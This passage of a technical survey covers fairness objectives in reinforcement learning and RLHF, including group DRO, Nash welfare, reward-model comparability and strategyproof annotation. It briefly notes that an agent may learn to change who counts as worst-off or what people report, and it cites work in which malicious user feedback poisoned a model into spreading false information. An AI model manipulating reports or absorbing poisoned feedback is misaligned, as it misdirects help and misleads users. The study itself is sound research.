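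Corrado and colleagues therefore use the weights as probabilities of practising each task. Their method, DRATS, combines this with soft weights and gradual updates. In one test, the agent had to learn to move six simulated bodies. DRATS was the only method to master both of the hardest, a four-legged robot called Ant and a humanoid. It spent 40 to 70 per cent of its practice on Ant early in training, while the other methods spent about 30 per cent and made no progress on it. On 50 robot-arm tasks, DRATS practised the hard ones two to three times as much as the other methods did and performed significantly better on them.

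These results are promising for training in simulation, but in many real settings the agent cannot choose whom it meets. A hospital's system cannot arrange to see more patients of the kind it treats badly, although its developers could collect more records about them. DRATS also measures the shortfall on each task against a target for that task, which by default is the highest return the agent has reached so far. If the agent has never done well by some party, the target for that party is low and the shortfall looks small. For tasks that the agent can clearly pass or fail, DRATS avoids this by starting from the highest possible target and lowering it only after the agent succeeds more than half the time.

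### Overfitting the smallest group

A model can also treat the worst-off group well in training and badly afterwards. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They trained image classifiers to minimise the loss of whichever group had the highest loss, an approach called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The other task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 1,387 of 162,770 examples.

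The table gives accuracy on new pictures, in per cent, for the group where each model did worst.

| Training regime | Birds: average loss | Birds: worst-group loss | Hair: average loss | Hair: worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Stopping early | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Under the standard regime, the networks memorised almost every training picture. Every group's training loss was then close to zero, so the worst-group objective had almost nothing left to improve, and in the hair task it made no difference. A strong penalty or early stopping prevented memorisation, and the objective then had an effect. When the network minimised the average loss instead, the same measures made results much worse for the smallest groups, because the network could no longer fit every case and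 fitted the rare ones poorly. Overall accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower under worst-group training with early stopping than when minimising the average loss under the standard regime.

Even then, accuracy for the smallest bird group was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is now the group's size and C is a constant the designer tunes. The added term is ten times as large for a group of 56 as for a group of 5,600, which pushes the algorithm towards a lower training loss in small groups.

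The problem persists with newer methods. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how large networks can still rely on misleading cues, such as the background of a picture, and reach near-perfect training accuracy on minority groups by memorising the exceptions. It recommends the same remedies. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) automates the choice of settings, using the worst group's loss on data held back from training. This worked fairly well even when the method assigned many training examples to the wrong group.

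Held-back data is also noisy. If it contains 50 members of the smallest group and the model is right about 85 per cent of them, the standard error of that accuracy is about 5 percentage points, so a designer who compares many settings may well pick one that scored well by chance. Wrong labels are another problem, because no amount of training removes the loss they produce. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, 2026) proves that an efficient algorithm can get within a constant factor of the best worst-group result despite arbitrary label errors, but only for a single artificial neuron.

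An agent that learns in a simulator can keep generating new episodes, so memorising is less of a risk. The risk is greater for reward models trained on a fixed set of human choices, especially when a maximin method fits a separate model to each small group.

### Steep functions near zero

Prioritarian objectives avoid switching, because every party keeps some weight and the weights change smoothly. But the weights can change very fast near zero. With log u, a party's weight is the slope, 1/u, which is 100 at u = 0.01 and 0.05 at u = 20. If returns respond one for one to the numbers being adjusted, a step size of 0.01 would change the worse-off party's return by 1 and the better-off party's by 0.0005. At ρ = 2, the weight at u = 0.01 is 10,000.

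The logarithm is undefined at zero and below, and noise can push an estimated return into that range even when the true return is positive. This happens about 16 per cent of the time when the standard error is as large as the true return. A program that computes the weight as 1/u would then get a negative number. An estimate of −0.01, for example, gives a weight of −100, so the update would push the party's return strongly down when it should push it up.

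Errors in positive estimates also distort the weights. Suppose the true return is 0.05 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09. The estimate is right on average, but the weight is either 100 or 11.1, which averages 55.6, when the correct weight is 20. The party therefore gets nearly three times the specified priority on average, and its weight varies ninefold between estimates. When errors are small compared with the return, the average proportional excess is roughly the square of the relative error, so a standard error of 10 per cent inflates the weight by only about 1 per cent.

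Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, showed that under general conditions this bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the number of episodes in a batch. Existing methods therefore need an amount of data proportional to 1/ε⁴ to come within ε of the best policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs 1/ε². Making ε ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much data with these methods, compared with 100 times as much in ordinary reinforcement learning.

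They fix this by estimating the weights from batches of random size. The algorithm starts with the weight computed from a single episode. It then draws a number q, which is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. It computes the weight from 2^q episodes and again from only the first half of them, multiplies the difference by 2^q, and adds the result to the starting weight. On average, the estimates from smaller batches cancel, leaving the estimate from the largest batch allowed. With a limit of 1,024 episodes, the algorithm uses about ten on average but has the same bias as an estimate based on all 1,024. This brings the data requirement back to 1/ε².

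Ganesh and Aggarwal also prove that the plain method reaches the same rate if the objective is smooth enough, because most of the bias then cancels by itself. Atkinson objectives are smooth enough only if every party's return stays above some positive level. The rate also leaves out a constant factor that grows quickly as that level approaches zero, so the worst-off parties remain the hardest to weight correctly.

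The common practical fix is a floor on utilities. Replacing any utility below 0.1 with 0.1 makes the objective flat there, so a party that falls below the floor loses all its priority. Using log(u + 0.1) is safer because a party's weight rises steadily to 10 as its utility u falls to zero.

Adding a constant to u inside the log weakens the absolute protection that log u gives a party at zero. Under log(u + 0.1), (0, 100, 100) beats (1, 1, 1) by 6.9 to 0.3. To rank (1, 1, 1) higher again, as log u does, the designer would have to add less than 0.0001, which lets the weights climb to 10,000 again.

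### Nash welfare and the number of parties

Mandal and Gan offer an argument for accepting these difficulties. They propose four axioms for judging policies by the parties' expected returns:

- Pareto optimality: a policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher.
- Anonymity: swapping the parties' names makes no difference.
- Continuity: if a policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good.
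- Independence with neutrality: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each party's returns under them.

If at least four actions are available in every state, Nash welfare is the only objective that satisfies all four axioms, apart from formulas that rank policies the same way. The minimum fails the first and last, and generalised Gini functions fail the last.

The argument depends mostly on the last axiom, which people who want to help the worst-off have reason to doubt. Moving from a policy with returns (2, 4) to one with returns (1, 10) halves the first party's return and multiplies the second party's by 2.5. Moving from (20, 4) to (10, 10) changes the returns by the same factors. Nash welfare ranks the second policy higher in both pairs. Maximin ranks (2, 4) higher in the first pair and (10, 10) higher in the second, because the party who loses from the move is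 badly off in the first pair and well off in the second. The axiom requires the same ranking in both pairs, however badly off that party is. Its advantage is that nobody gains influence when a designer measures their reward in smaller units.

Nash welfare gives the worst-off some protection. Mandal and Gan prove that each of n parties gets at least 1/n of what it would get under the maximin policy, so with ten parties the guarantee is only a tenth of that amount.

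They then ask how much welfare an agent loses while learning an unknown environment. Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities, plans as if the most favourable ones were true, and narrows the range after each episode. Regret here is the total shortfall in welfare over T episodes of H steps each, with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The table omits constants and logarithms.

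| Objective | Algorithm's regret is at most | No algorithm can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Generalised Gini | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Nash welfare | nH^(n+1)S√(AT) | n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAT) |

The bounds grow exponentially with the number of parties for Nash welfare, but do not depend on it for the minimum and the Gini functions. With Nash welfare and episodes of 20 steps, going from two parties to three multiplies the lower bound by 15. These results are for the ex ante objective, not the ex post one, for which even planning is hard.

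Much of the exponential growth arises because Mandal and Gan measure the shortfall in the product of returns, which can itself be as large as Hⁿ. In the example behind their lower bound, all parties receive the same rewards, so the geometric mean equals one party's return. Measured in the geometric mean, the shortfall there doesn't grow with the number of parties.

The difficulty with the Gini functions is computing time. Planning for the minimum or for Nash welfare takes a manageable number of steps, but planning for a Gini function involves a constraint for every possible ordering of the parties, and ten parties have over 3.6 million orderings.

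Changing the unit still leaves some difficulties with Nash welfare. Suppose nine parties have a return of 1 and the tenth has a return of 0, which the agent measures as 0.001. Like the earlier table of Atkinson scores, the table shows the return that would give the same score if every party had it.

| Objective | True level | Measured level | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (ρ = 0) | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.0001 |
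| ρ = 0.5 | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.006 |
| Nash welfare (ρ = 1) | 0 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| ρ = 2 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The error is largest for Nash welfare and falls again as priority to the worst-off becomes stronger. Cousins's general bounds follow the same pattern. Halving the error takes four times as much data for the minimum, whereas for Nash welfare with ten equal groups, the amount guaranteed to be enough rises by a factor of about a million.

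At ρ = 2, a designer can maximise the equally shared level instead of the sum of −1/u. Both rank lists of expected returns identically, but with ten parties the slope of the level never exceeds 10, while the slope of −1/u has no limit. The substitution works only for ex ante objectives. If the designer scores each episode separately, averaging levels instead of sums changes how the objective treats risk and turns it into Fleurbaey's method from the section on risk.

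## How a system decides who is worst-off

An agent can identify the worst-off party only if its estimates of each party's return share a scale. More episodes make those estimates more accurate, but they don't put them on the same scale. Even if two reward models each predict one group's choices perfectly, comparing their outputs may not show which group is doing worse.

### What has to be comparable

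Economists test comparisons of welfare by changing the scale. If two sets of numbers carry the same information about people's welfare, a welfare function should rank the options the same way with either set. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treated such conditions as limits on which information may count. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, review the theorem that no ranking can both treat people impartially and count a gain for everyone as an improvement unless it uses some comparison of welfare between people.

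Maximin requires comparing utility levels to find whether one party is better or worse off than another, but it doesn't require measuring the size of the difference. Taking the logarithm of every utility in policies A, B and C leaves B with the highest minimum, but the policy with the highest sum changes from A to C. All parties' utilities must still be on the same scale, because stretching only one party's numbers can change who is worst-off.

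Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that if we can compare people's levels of welfare but not the sizes of their gains and losses, a few standard conditions lead to maximin. A designer can therefore end up with maximin because they have so little information about welfare, even if they don't believe in extreme priority for the worst-off.

Adding up the parties' utilities requires a common unit, so that one party's gain can be weighed against another's loss. It doesn't require comparable levels, because adding a constant to one party's utility raises every policy's total equally, leaving their ranking unchanged.

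The Atkinson form needs comparable levels, a common unit and a meaningful zero. Roberts shows that without the zero, when only levels and differences are meaningful, an objective can't become more averse to inequality as the gap widens. If it treats (10, 10) as exactly as good as (8, 14), it must also treat (10, 10) as exactly as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18), which halve and double the distances from 10. An Atkinson objective can become more averse as the gap widens. At ρ = 2, for example, it ranks (8, 14) above (10, 10) but (6, 18) below it.

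Nash welfare needs no common unit, since doubling one party's utilities doubles the product for every policy and leaves the ranking unchanged. It does need a zero for each party, because moving one party's zero can change the ranking. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that when each person has a zero but there is no common unit, a continuous welfare function that rises whenever everyone gains must be a product of powers of the utilities. Nash welfare is the version with equal powers. If utilities can also be negative, the only possibility is a dictatorship, in which one person's utility determines the ranking.

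| Objective | Compares levels | Needs a common unit | Needs a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | No | Yes | No |
| Maximin and leximin | Yes | No | No |
| Rank weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Atkinson, ρ above 0 but not 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash welfare (ρ = 1) | No | No | One for each party |

### Where to put zero

For a whole life, a natural zero is the point where the life is neither worth living nor worth not living. Some lives may fall below it, and the Atkinson form does not work for negative utilities. One apparent fix is to set zero at the lowest level anyone has under any available option, so that no utility is negative.

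Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, shows why setting zero at the lowest available level fails. Two people are equally miserable, and a planner can either benefit both by 1 unit or benefit one of them by 3. With zero at the lowest level, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and at ρ = 0.5 the planner helps both. Adding a third option that makes both people 100 units worse off moves the zero, even though nobody would choose that option. The original options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the planner now helps only one person. A learning system that sets zero at the lowest return it has seen so far has the same weakness, because a single disastrous episode can change whom it helps.

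Nebel also argues that welfare functions should apply to quantities with units, not to bare numbers. Doubling everyone's welfare and halving the unit both double the numbers, but only the first changes how well off people are. A designer using the exponential function could write it as −exp(−u/k), with k in the same unit as u. Anyone who rescales the rewards must then rescale k by the same factor, which keeps the priority given to the worse-off the same.

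### Reward models learn differences, not levels

Reward models make the problem of levels much worse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on r(A) − r(B). Adding a constant c to both rewards changes nothing:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the learned reward approaches the true one only up to an additive constant.

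Suppose a policy's expected reward is 0.4 for one group and 0.6 for another, each measured by the group's own reward model. Maximin gives priority to the first group, which has the lower score. Subtracting 0.3 from every reward in the second group's model doesn't change the choices the model predicts, but it lowers that group's score to 0.3, so maximin gives priority to the second group instead.

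The constant can also change which policy wins. If an alternative policy gives the groups 0.5 and 0.45 on the original scales, its minimum of 0.45 beats the first policy's 0.4. After the subtraction, it loses because its minimum is 0.15 and the first policy's is 0.3. More comparisons of the same kind can't settle which scale is right, so the choice of policy may depend on accidents such as a network's starting values. MaxMin-RLHF compares separately fitted rewards in this way.

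Even when one reward model scores everybody, its rewards for different prompts need not share a scale because, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The same paper reports that the Skywork reward model gave the same response a higher reward when the prompt described the user as white or male. A maximin agent could mistake such a difference for a difference in how well people are served.

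Ordinary training doesn't have to decide who is worst-off, because it compares only answers to the same prompt. GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a batch of answers to each prompt and subtracts the batch's average reward from each answer's reward. If a developer instead subtracted each group's own average, every group would average zero and no group would count as worst-off.

A rough idea of the constant may be enough. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, studied cases between full comparability and none. Roberts quotes Sen's example that we can easily accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even without an exact exchange rate between his gain and their losses. Sen's method considers every plausible scale and draws a conclusion only if it holds on all of them. In the example with 0.4 and 0.6, if the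 second group's constant could be off by at most 0.1 in either direction, the first group is worst-off on every plausible scale. If it could be off by 0.3, the method can't determine which group is worst-off.

### Choosing a baseline

A constant added to all of a group's scores cancels when a designer subtracts one of those scores from another. The designer can measure a group's gain over a reference model, its shortfall from the best any policy could achieve for it (its regret), or the share of the possible gain it has received. A different group can be worst-off under each measure.

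| Group | Reference model | Current policy | Best achievable | Gain | Regret | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| 3 | −2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 60% |

Group 1 has the smallest gain, group 2 has the smallest share, and group 3 has the largest regret. Adding a constant to all three of a group's rewards would not change these results, so the designer needs some other reason to choose one measure over the others.

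Comparing groups by their gains over a reference model assumes that the model served every group equally well. If it was trained mostly on English text, speakers of other languages were worse served to begin with, and their gains don't reflect that. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) also subtracts a baseline policy's expected reward in a maximin objective, but its adversary chooses among reward models that fit the data, not among groups. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes using "I don't know" as a reference answer. That would put groups on a common scale only if getting no answer were equally bad for all of them, and getting no answer to a medical question is probably worse for someone who has no doctor to ask.

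Using regret to identify the worst-off assumes that all groups would be equally well off if each got its best policy. A group that no policy can help has zero regret, however badly off it is. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) counts this as an advantage when training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, because the adversary then gains nothing by choosing hopeless situations. Regret is a sensible way to decide where to direct effort, but it doesn't measure well who is badly off.

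Regret also depends on the best achievable reward. If a new technique raised that reward for group 1 from 6.5 to 12, the group's regret would rise to 6 and it would become the worst-off group, although nothing had changed for its members. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a limit on regret for one set of policies doesn't generally carry over to another set, so it estimates each stakeholder's utilities themselves.

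A system can compare parties without a common unit by measuring the share of its possible gain that each one receives. Like dividing each party's utility by its maximum, this method ignores the disadvantage of being hard to help.

### What a unit of reward measures

Even after the constant is removed, the unit can make scores hard to compare. In a Bradley-Terry model, a gap of one unit means that people choose the higher-scored answer 73 per cent of the time, so the size of a gap reflects how consistently people choose as well as how much they care.

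Suppose two groups would benefit equally from a better answer. Members of the first group choose it over the alternative 88 per cent of the time, while members of the second are more easily distracted and choose it 73 per cent of the time. The fitted reward for the better answer exceeds that for the alternative by 2 in the first group but only 1 in the second. If the designer compares gains, the distracted group looks worse off than it is and gets extra priority, but if the designer compares regret, its losses look half as large as the first group's and it gets too little.

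*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) defends a related way of comparing people. People can't perceive very small differences, so their choices reveal the smallest difference each person notices, which can serve as a unit of comparison. The drawback is that a person who notices finer differences has more units between the same two options, and so may count for more.

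Roberts describes a cruder estimate for cases where only people's rankings are known. Each person's worst option scores 0, the next 1, and so on, as in the Borda count voting rule. This treats every step in a ranking as an equal gain. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), fitting one Bradley-Terry model to the choices of people who disagree also combines those choices by Borda count, so ordinary RLHF relies on much the same estimate.

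A designer could instead ask a panel of judges who is worst-off, but the judges may disagree. *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Roberts, 1996) examines rules for merging their comparisons into one set. If the comparisons cover only levels and differences of utility, the only way to meet a few mild conditions is to follow a single judge.

### Individuals inside groups

Even if utility is measured perfectly, a group's average can hide its worst-off members. Suppose that in the first of two groups, 19 members have a utility of 20 and one has a utility of 1, while all 20 members of the second group have a utility of 10. The averages are 19.05 and 10. Maximin over group averages would therefore prioritize the second group, even though the worst-off person is in the first.

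Most theories of justice concern individuals, though Rawls's is a notable exception. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) argue in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that replacing "individual" with "group" in a theory of justice can therefore contradict the theory. For maximin, they suggest looking at the average utility of the worst-off 5 per cent of individuals, since the single worst-off person could be an outlier.

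Hertweck and colleagues would apply maximin to individuals, but they still see a use for groups. Six people might earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour, with three from each of two equally talented and motivated groups. In one society the groups alternate up the wage scale, and in another a marginalised group has the three lowest wages. Maximin and leximin rank the two societies equally, but the second shows a pattern of disadvantage. After applying maximin, Hertweck and colleagues would therefore check whether members of each group are about equally likely to be in the bottom 5 per cent. They acknowledge that enforcing this equality could lead to levelling down.

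Broad groups can also distort regret. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) describes a treatment that is best on average for a mixed population but seriously harms one subgroup. If the planner measures regret against the best average for the whole population, regret is zero for both subgroups, including the harmed one.

### Whose preferences define success

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the central welfare question is whose preferences a system is aligned to. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show how much this matters with an example of two equally large groups. In one group, 80 per cent of people prefer answer A, and in the other, 20 per cent do. A model that reverses these figures still predicts correctly that half of all people prefer A, but its prediction for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points.

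A review of 70 works available by mid-October 2026 found that only 29 stated both what the model should do about disagreement and which real population it should be judged against. Some works aimed to cover the range of views people hold, but none of those that met the criteria tested this separately for countries or subgroups.

Smaller groups reveal more detail but leave less data on each group. In a survey of 1,000 people, an estimate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Dividing the sample evenly into 50 groups by age, gender and religion raises the standard error to about 11 points for each group, so the group that looks worst-off may only look that way because of sampling error. An and Du add that developers often don't know which group an annotator belongs to. Expectation-maximisation can sort annotators by their choices, but groups with similar tastes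 may not be the ones at a disadvantage.

### Groups nobody has labelled

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to protect groups without identifying their members. It addresses a feedback loop in which people leave a service that works badly for them, their group's share of the training data shrinks, and the service gets worse for the members who remain.

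The designer chooses only the size of the smallest group to protect, as a share α of the population. Let ℓ be a person's loss, which is high when the model serves that person badly. For any number η, the average loss in every group of at least that size is no more than

η + √(average of max(ℓ − η, 0)² / α)

where the average covers the whole population. This holds because a group with share α can't have an average squared excess over η more than 1/α times the population's. Hashimoto and colleagues train the model to minimise a bound of this form. If 80 per cent of people have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 3, setting α = 0.2 and η = 1 gives a bound of 3, which is exactly the loss of the badly served fifth.

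In a test with a text autocomplete system, the method improved satisfaction among minority users. But it protects every group above the chosen size, including groups whose members share nothing except a high loss. As with other loss-based methods, that loss may come from wrong labels or unpredictable choices. The method also can't count people who have left the service, because they are no longer in the data.

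## Manipulating who counts as worst-off

Deliberate deception can send help to the wrong party, as can honest mistakes about how well off people are or how they are grouped. Giving extra weight to the worst-off gives people a reason to appear worse off than they are. Whoever defines the groups can hide a badly-off party or invent one, and the agent may learn to change who counts or what people report.

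### Understating one's own welfare

Suppose two parties share one unit of some good. The first party's utility equals its share, x, and the second's equals the rest, 1 − x. Maximin equalises the two utilities, so each party gets half. If the first party reports only half its true utility, maximin equalises x/2 and 1 − x, and the first party gets 2/3. If it reports a tenth, it gets 10/11.

This lie doesn't change the allocation that maximises Nash welfare, and neither does any other change in one party's unit. But if the first party subtracts 0.2 from its reported utility, the chosen allocation maximises (x − 0.2)(1 − x), which gives that party 0.6.

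The next table shows the first party's share when it multiplies its utility by some factor and the second party is honest.

| Objective | Reports half | Reports the truth | Reports double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (ρ = 0) | 0 | Any share | 1 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Nash welfare (ρ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ρ = 2 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Maximin | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Each objective can be manipulated by lying about the information it uses. Exaggerating helps the liar when ρ is below 1, and understating helps when ρ is above 1. Subtracting 0.2 successfully manipulates Nash welfare but has no effect under the plain sum.

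A designer can block lies about scale by requiring everyone's utilities to add up to the same total, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out. People can still lie about how much they value one item relative to another. Suppose Ann and Bob will each get either a laptop or a phone. Ann values the laptop at 0.6 and the phone at 0.4, while Bob values them at 0.8 and 0.2. Maximin gives Ann the phone and Bob the laptop, so her utility is 0.4 and his is 0.8. If Ann claims that the laptop is worth 1 to her and the phone nothing, giving her the phone would make the minimum zero. She therefore gets the laptop, which raises her true utility to 0.6 and lowers Bob's to 0.2. The lie also works under Nash welfare.

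Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, proved that this weakness is general when the items are indivisible. They call a method obviously manipulable if some lie improves either the best or the worst outcome a person could get across everything the others might report. Maximising the minimum or the Nash product is obviously manipulable for any number of people. Maximising the sum can avoid this if there are at least three people and everyone's values add up to the same total, though some lies may still benefit the person telling them.

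People can also gain by lying to a method that penalises inequality. *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality* (2018) proves this for methods that minimise the Gini index or an index of envy. For a single division of one object, *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) concludes that the only fair rule under which nobody can gain by lying is an equal split, which ignores what people report. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) describes a less drastic remedy, the Partial Allocation mechanism. It gives people no reason to lie and achieves at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the best possible Nash welfare, but it has to leave some of the goods unallocated.

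### Lying through choices

Annotators who train a language model choose between answers instead of reporting numbers, but they can still choose as if they had different preferences. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by doing this. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. In the paper's example, two annotators judge answers A and B, and the first gains by pretending to dislike a feature of answer A that makes no difference to her.

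| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator's true utility | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| First annotator's reported utility | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second annotator's utility | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| True minimum | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Reported minimum | 0 | 0.375 |

When the annotators choose honestly, the method selects A. The lie makes it select B, which raises the first annotator's utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the true minimum from 0.5 to 0.375. Total welfare rises slightly in this example, so the lie defeats only the maximin aim. If the model can choose between the two answers at random, the lie makes it give B 57 per cent of the time, and the first annotator still gains.

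This is a proof by example that assumes perfect estimates of the reported rewards and leaves out the KL penalty. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed in a trained model that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users, who could only rate existing answers, was enough to make the model spread false information, though these users were not trying to claim the priority given to the worst-off.

### What strategyproof training costs

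Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that total welfare under any strategyproof method can fall to 1/k of the best achievable, where k is the number of annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, the result that a strategyproof voting rule with at least three options must either always follow one voter or only choose between the same two options. A strategyproof rule that uses chance can only pick at random among rules of these kinds.

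Suppose each of k annotators has a different favourite answer worth 1 to them, all share a second choice worth almost 1, and every other answer is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice gives a total utility of nearly k, while any one annotator's favourite gives about 1, a loss of about 90 per cent with ten annotators. A rule that can only choose between two fixed answers does no better if both are worthless. The theorem concerns total welfare, but the loss in this example is just as bad under maximin. Choosing a random annotator's favourite lowers everyone's expected utility from almost 1 to about 1/k, and always choosing the same annotator's favourite leaves the lowest utility close to zero.

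The proposed method avoids this limit by adding assumptions and using a median. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and trains the policy on the medians, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose an annotator likes a feature that the median annotator dislikes. Exaggerating this preference does not move the median, and pretending to dislike the feature can only move the median further from what the annotator wants, so the annotator has nothing to gain by lying.

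This argument holds only if rewards are a weighted sum of known features and the policy can set each feature independently. Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can shift the median. If the comparisons cover a wide enough range of behaviour, quadrupling the number per annotator halves the limit on what an annotator can gain by lying. Total welfare approaches its maximum as the number of annotators grows, provided that the number of comparisons per annotator grows faster than the square of the number of annotators.

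That result also concerns total welfare, and the median suits maximin poorly. If three annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and two give it −4, the median is 1, so the policy provides as much of the feature as it can. The two annotators who lose have no influence on the outcome. Total welfare also falls, because the average weight is −1. The guarantee therefore depends on the median being close to the average.

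Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied simpler strategyproof methods. In one, participants vote separately on each choice between two answers, and an extra vote for an answer never makes the system less likely to give it. In another, called random dictatorship, the system picks a participant at random and answers as that person would. A single model can match this lottery's expected effect on everyone's welfare, either exactly or as closely as the designer likes.

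Random dictatorship ignores how much people care. Suppose nine people prefer answer A by 1 unit each and one prefers B by 20. The lottery selects A 90 per cent of the time, although B gives higher total welfare and A leaves the tenth person far worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the loss in total welfare can be arbitrarily large. On four sets of real human choices, including decisions about kidney allocation and food donations, the loss was limited because such lopsided conflicts didn't arise.

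Their results partly vindicate ordinary RLHF. If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, and the model later faces the same mix of choices as in training, pooled training has the same effect on welfare as the first method, so annotators gain nothing by lying. But annotators who choose less consistently can gain influence by acting more decisive than they are. Annotators can also gain by lying when developers push the model towards its highest-scoring answer, as they usually do. An and Du note that annotators may gain by misreporting when training combines choices by something like a Borda count. For example, someone who ranks A first, B second and C third can claim to prefer C to B, which lowers the score of B, A's closest rival.

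Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise total welfare while keeping everyone above a floor, which can be set at the maximin level. On data from 2,387 annotators, some people did worse under random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and the plain sum than if the model had chosen at random. Floors removed this harm but lowered average welfare. The researchers did not prove that the method is strategyproof. Because the floors depend on reported preferences, people can also manipulate a maximin floor with the halving lie from the first example.

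### Copies and invented parties

When one outcome is chosen for everyone, registering the same party twice does not change the minimum, since (1, 1, 6, 7) has the same minimum as (1, 6, 7). Duplicates do give that party more influence under the plain sum, Nash welfare and other prioritarian sums, and they can change the other parties' rank weights. They can also change leximin's ranking when two outcomes have the same minimum. Leximin ranks (1, 3, 9) above (2, 1, 9), but if the first party is registered twice, the sorted lists become (1, 1, 3, 9) and (1, 2, 2, 9), and leximin ranks the second outcome higher.

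Maximin loses this resistance when each name receives its own share. If one of two people registers under two names, maximin divides the unit into three equal parts and that person gets two of them. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives an example in which a reward of 10 is divided equally among all names and each name costs 0.1 to create. If three others use one name each, a participant gets 2.4 after costs with one name and 3.8 with two. The payoff peaks at about 6.8 with 14 names. A second name would be unprofitable only if each name cost more than 1.5.

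If people can create as many names as they like, the designer can discourage copies by giving out less of the reward in total as the number of names grows. With equal shares, two shares among n + 1 names must be worth no more than one share among n, so each of n names can receive at most 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the reward. Three honest people would receive at most three quarters of it between them, and ten would receive at most about 2 per cent.

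Voting theory explains why exact copies of an agent don't affect maximin when the outcome is shared. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) consider rules under which nobody gains by repeating their vote and nobody loses by voting. Under such a rule, a duplicate vote must change nothing. If the voter preferred the outcome with the duplicate, they would gain by repeating their vote. If they preferred the outcome without it, the duplicate, treated as a voter with the same preferences, would lose by voting. Among rules for choosing a set of items, those that require either one vote or unanimity to include each item satisfy both conditions when people's preferences about the items are separable. Extra names add no power under these rules because one vote is already enough to include an item in the first case or exclude it in the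 second.

Invented parties with different preferences are much harder to guard against. Suppose option X gives two real parties utilities of (4, 9) and option Y gives them (5, 5). Maximin selects Y. If the second party prefers X, it can invent a third party with a utility of 8 under X and 1 under Y, and maximin then selects X. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* shows that a voting rule can respond very little to voters if it must treat all options alike, resist extra votes of every kind and never penalise voting. Such a rule must choose an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random, follows the voters if they are unanimous, and tosses a coin if they aren't.

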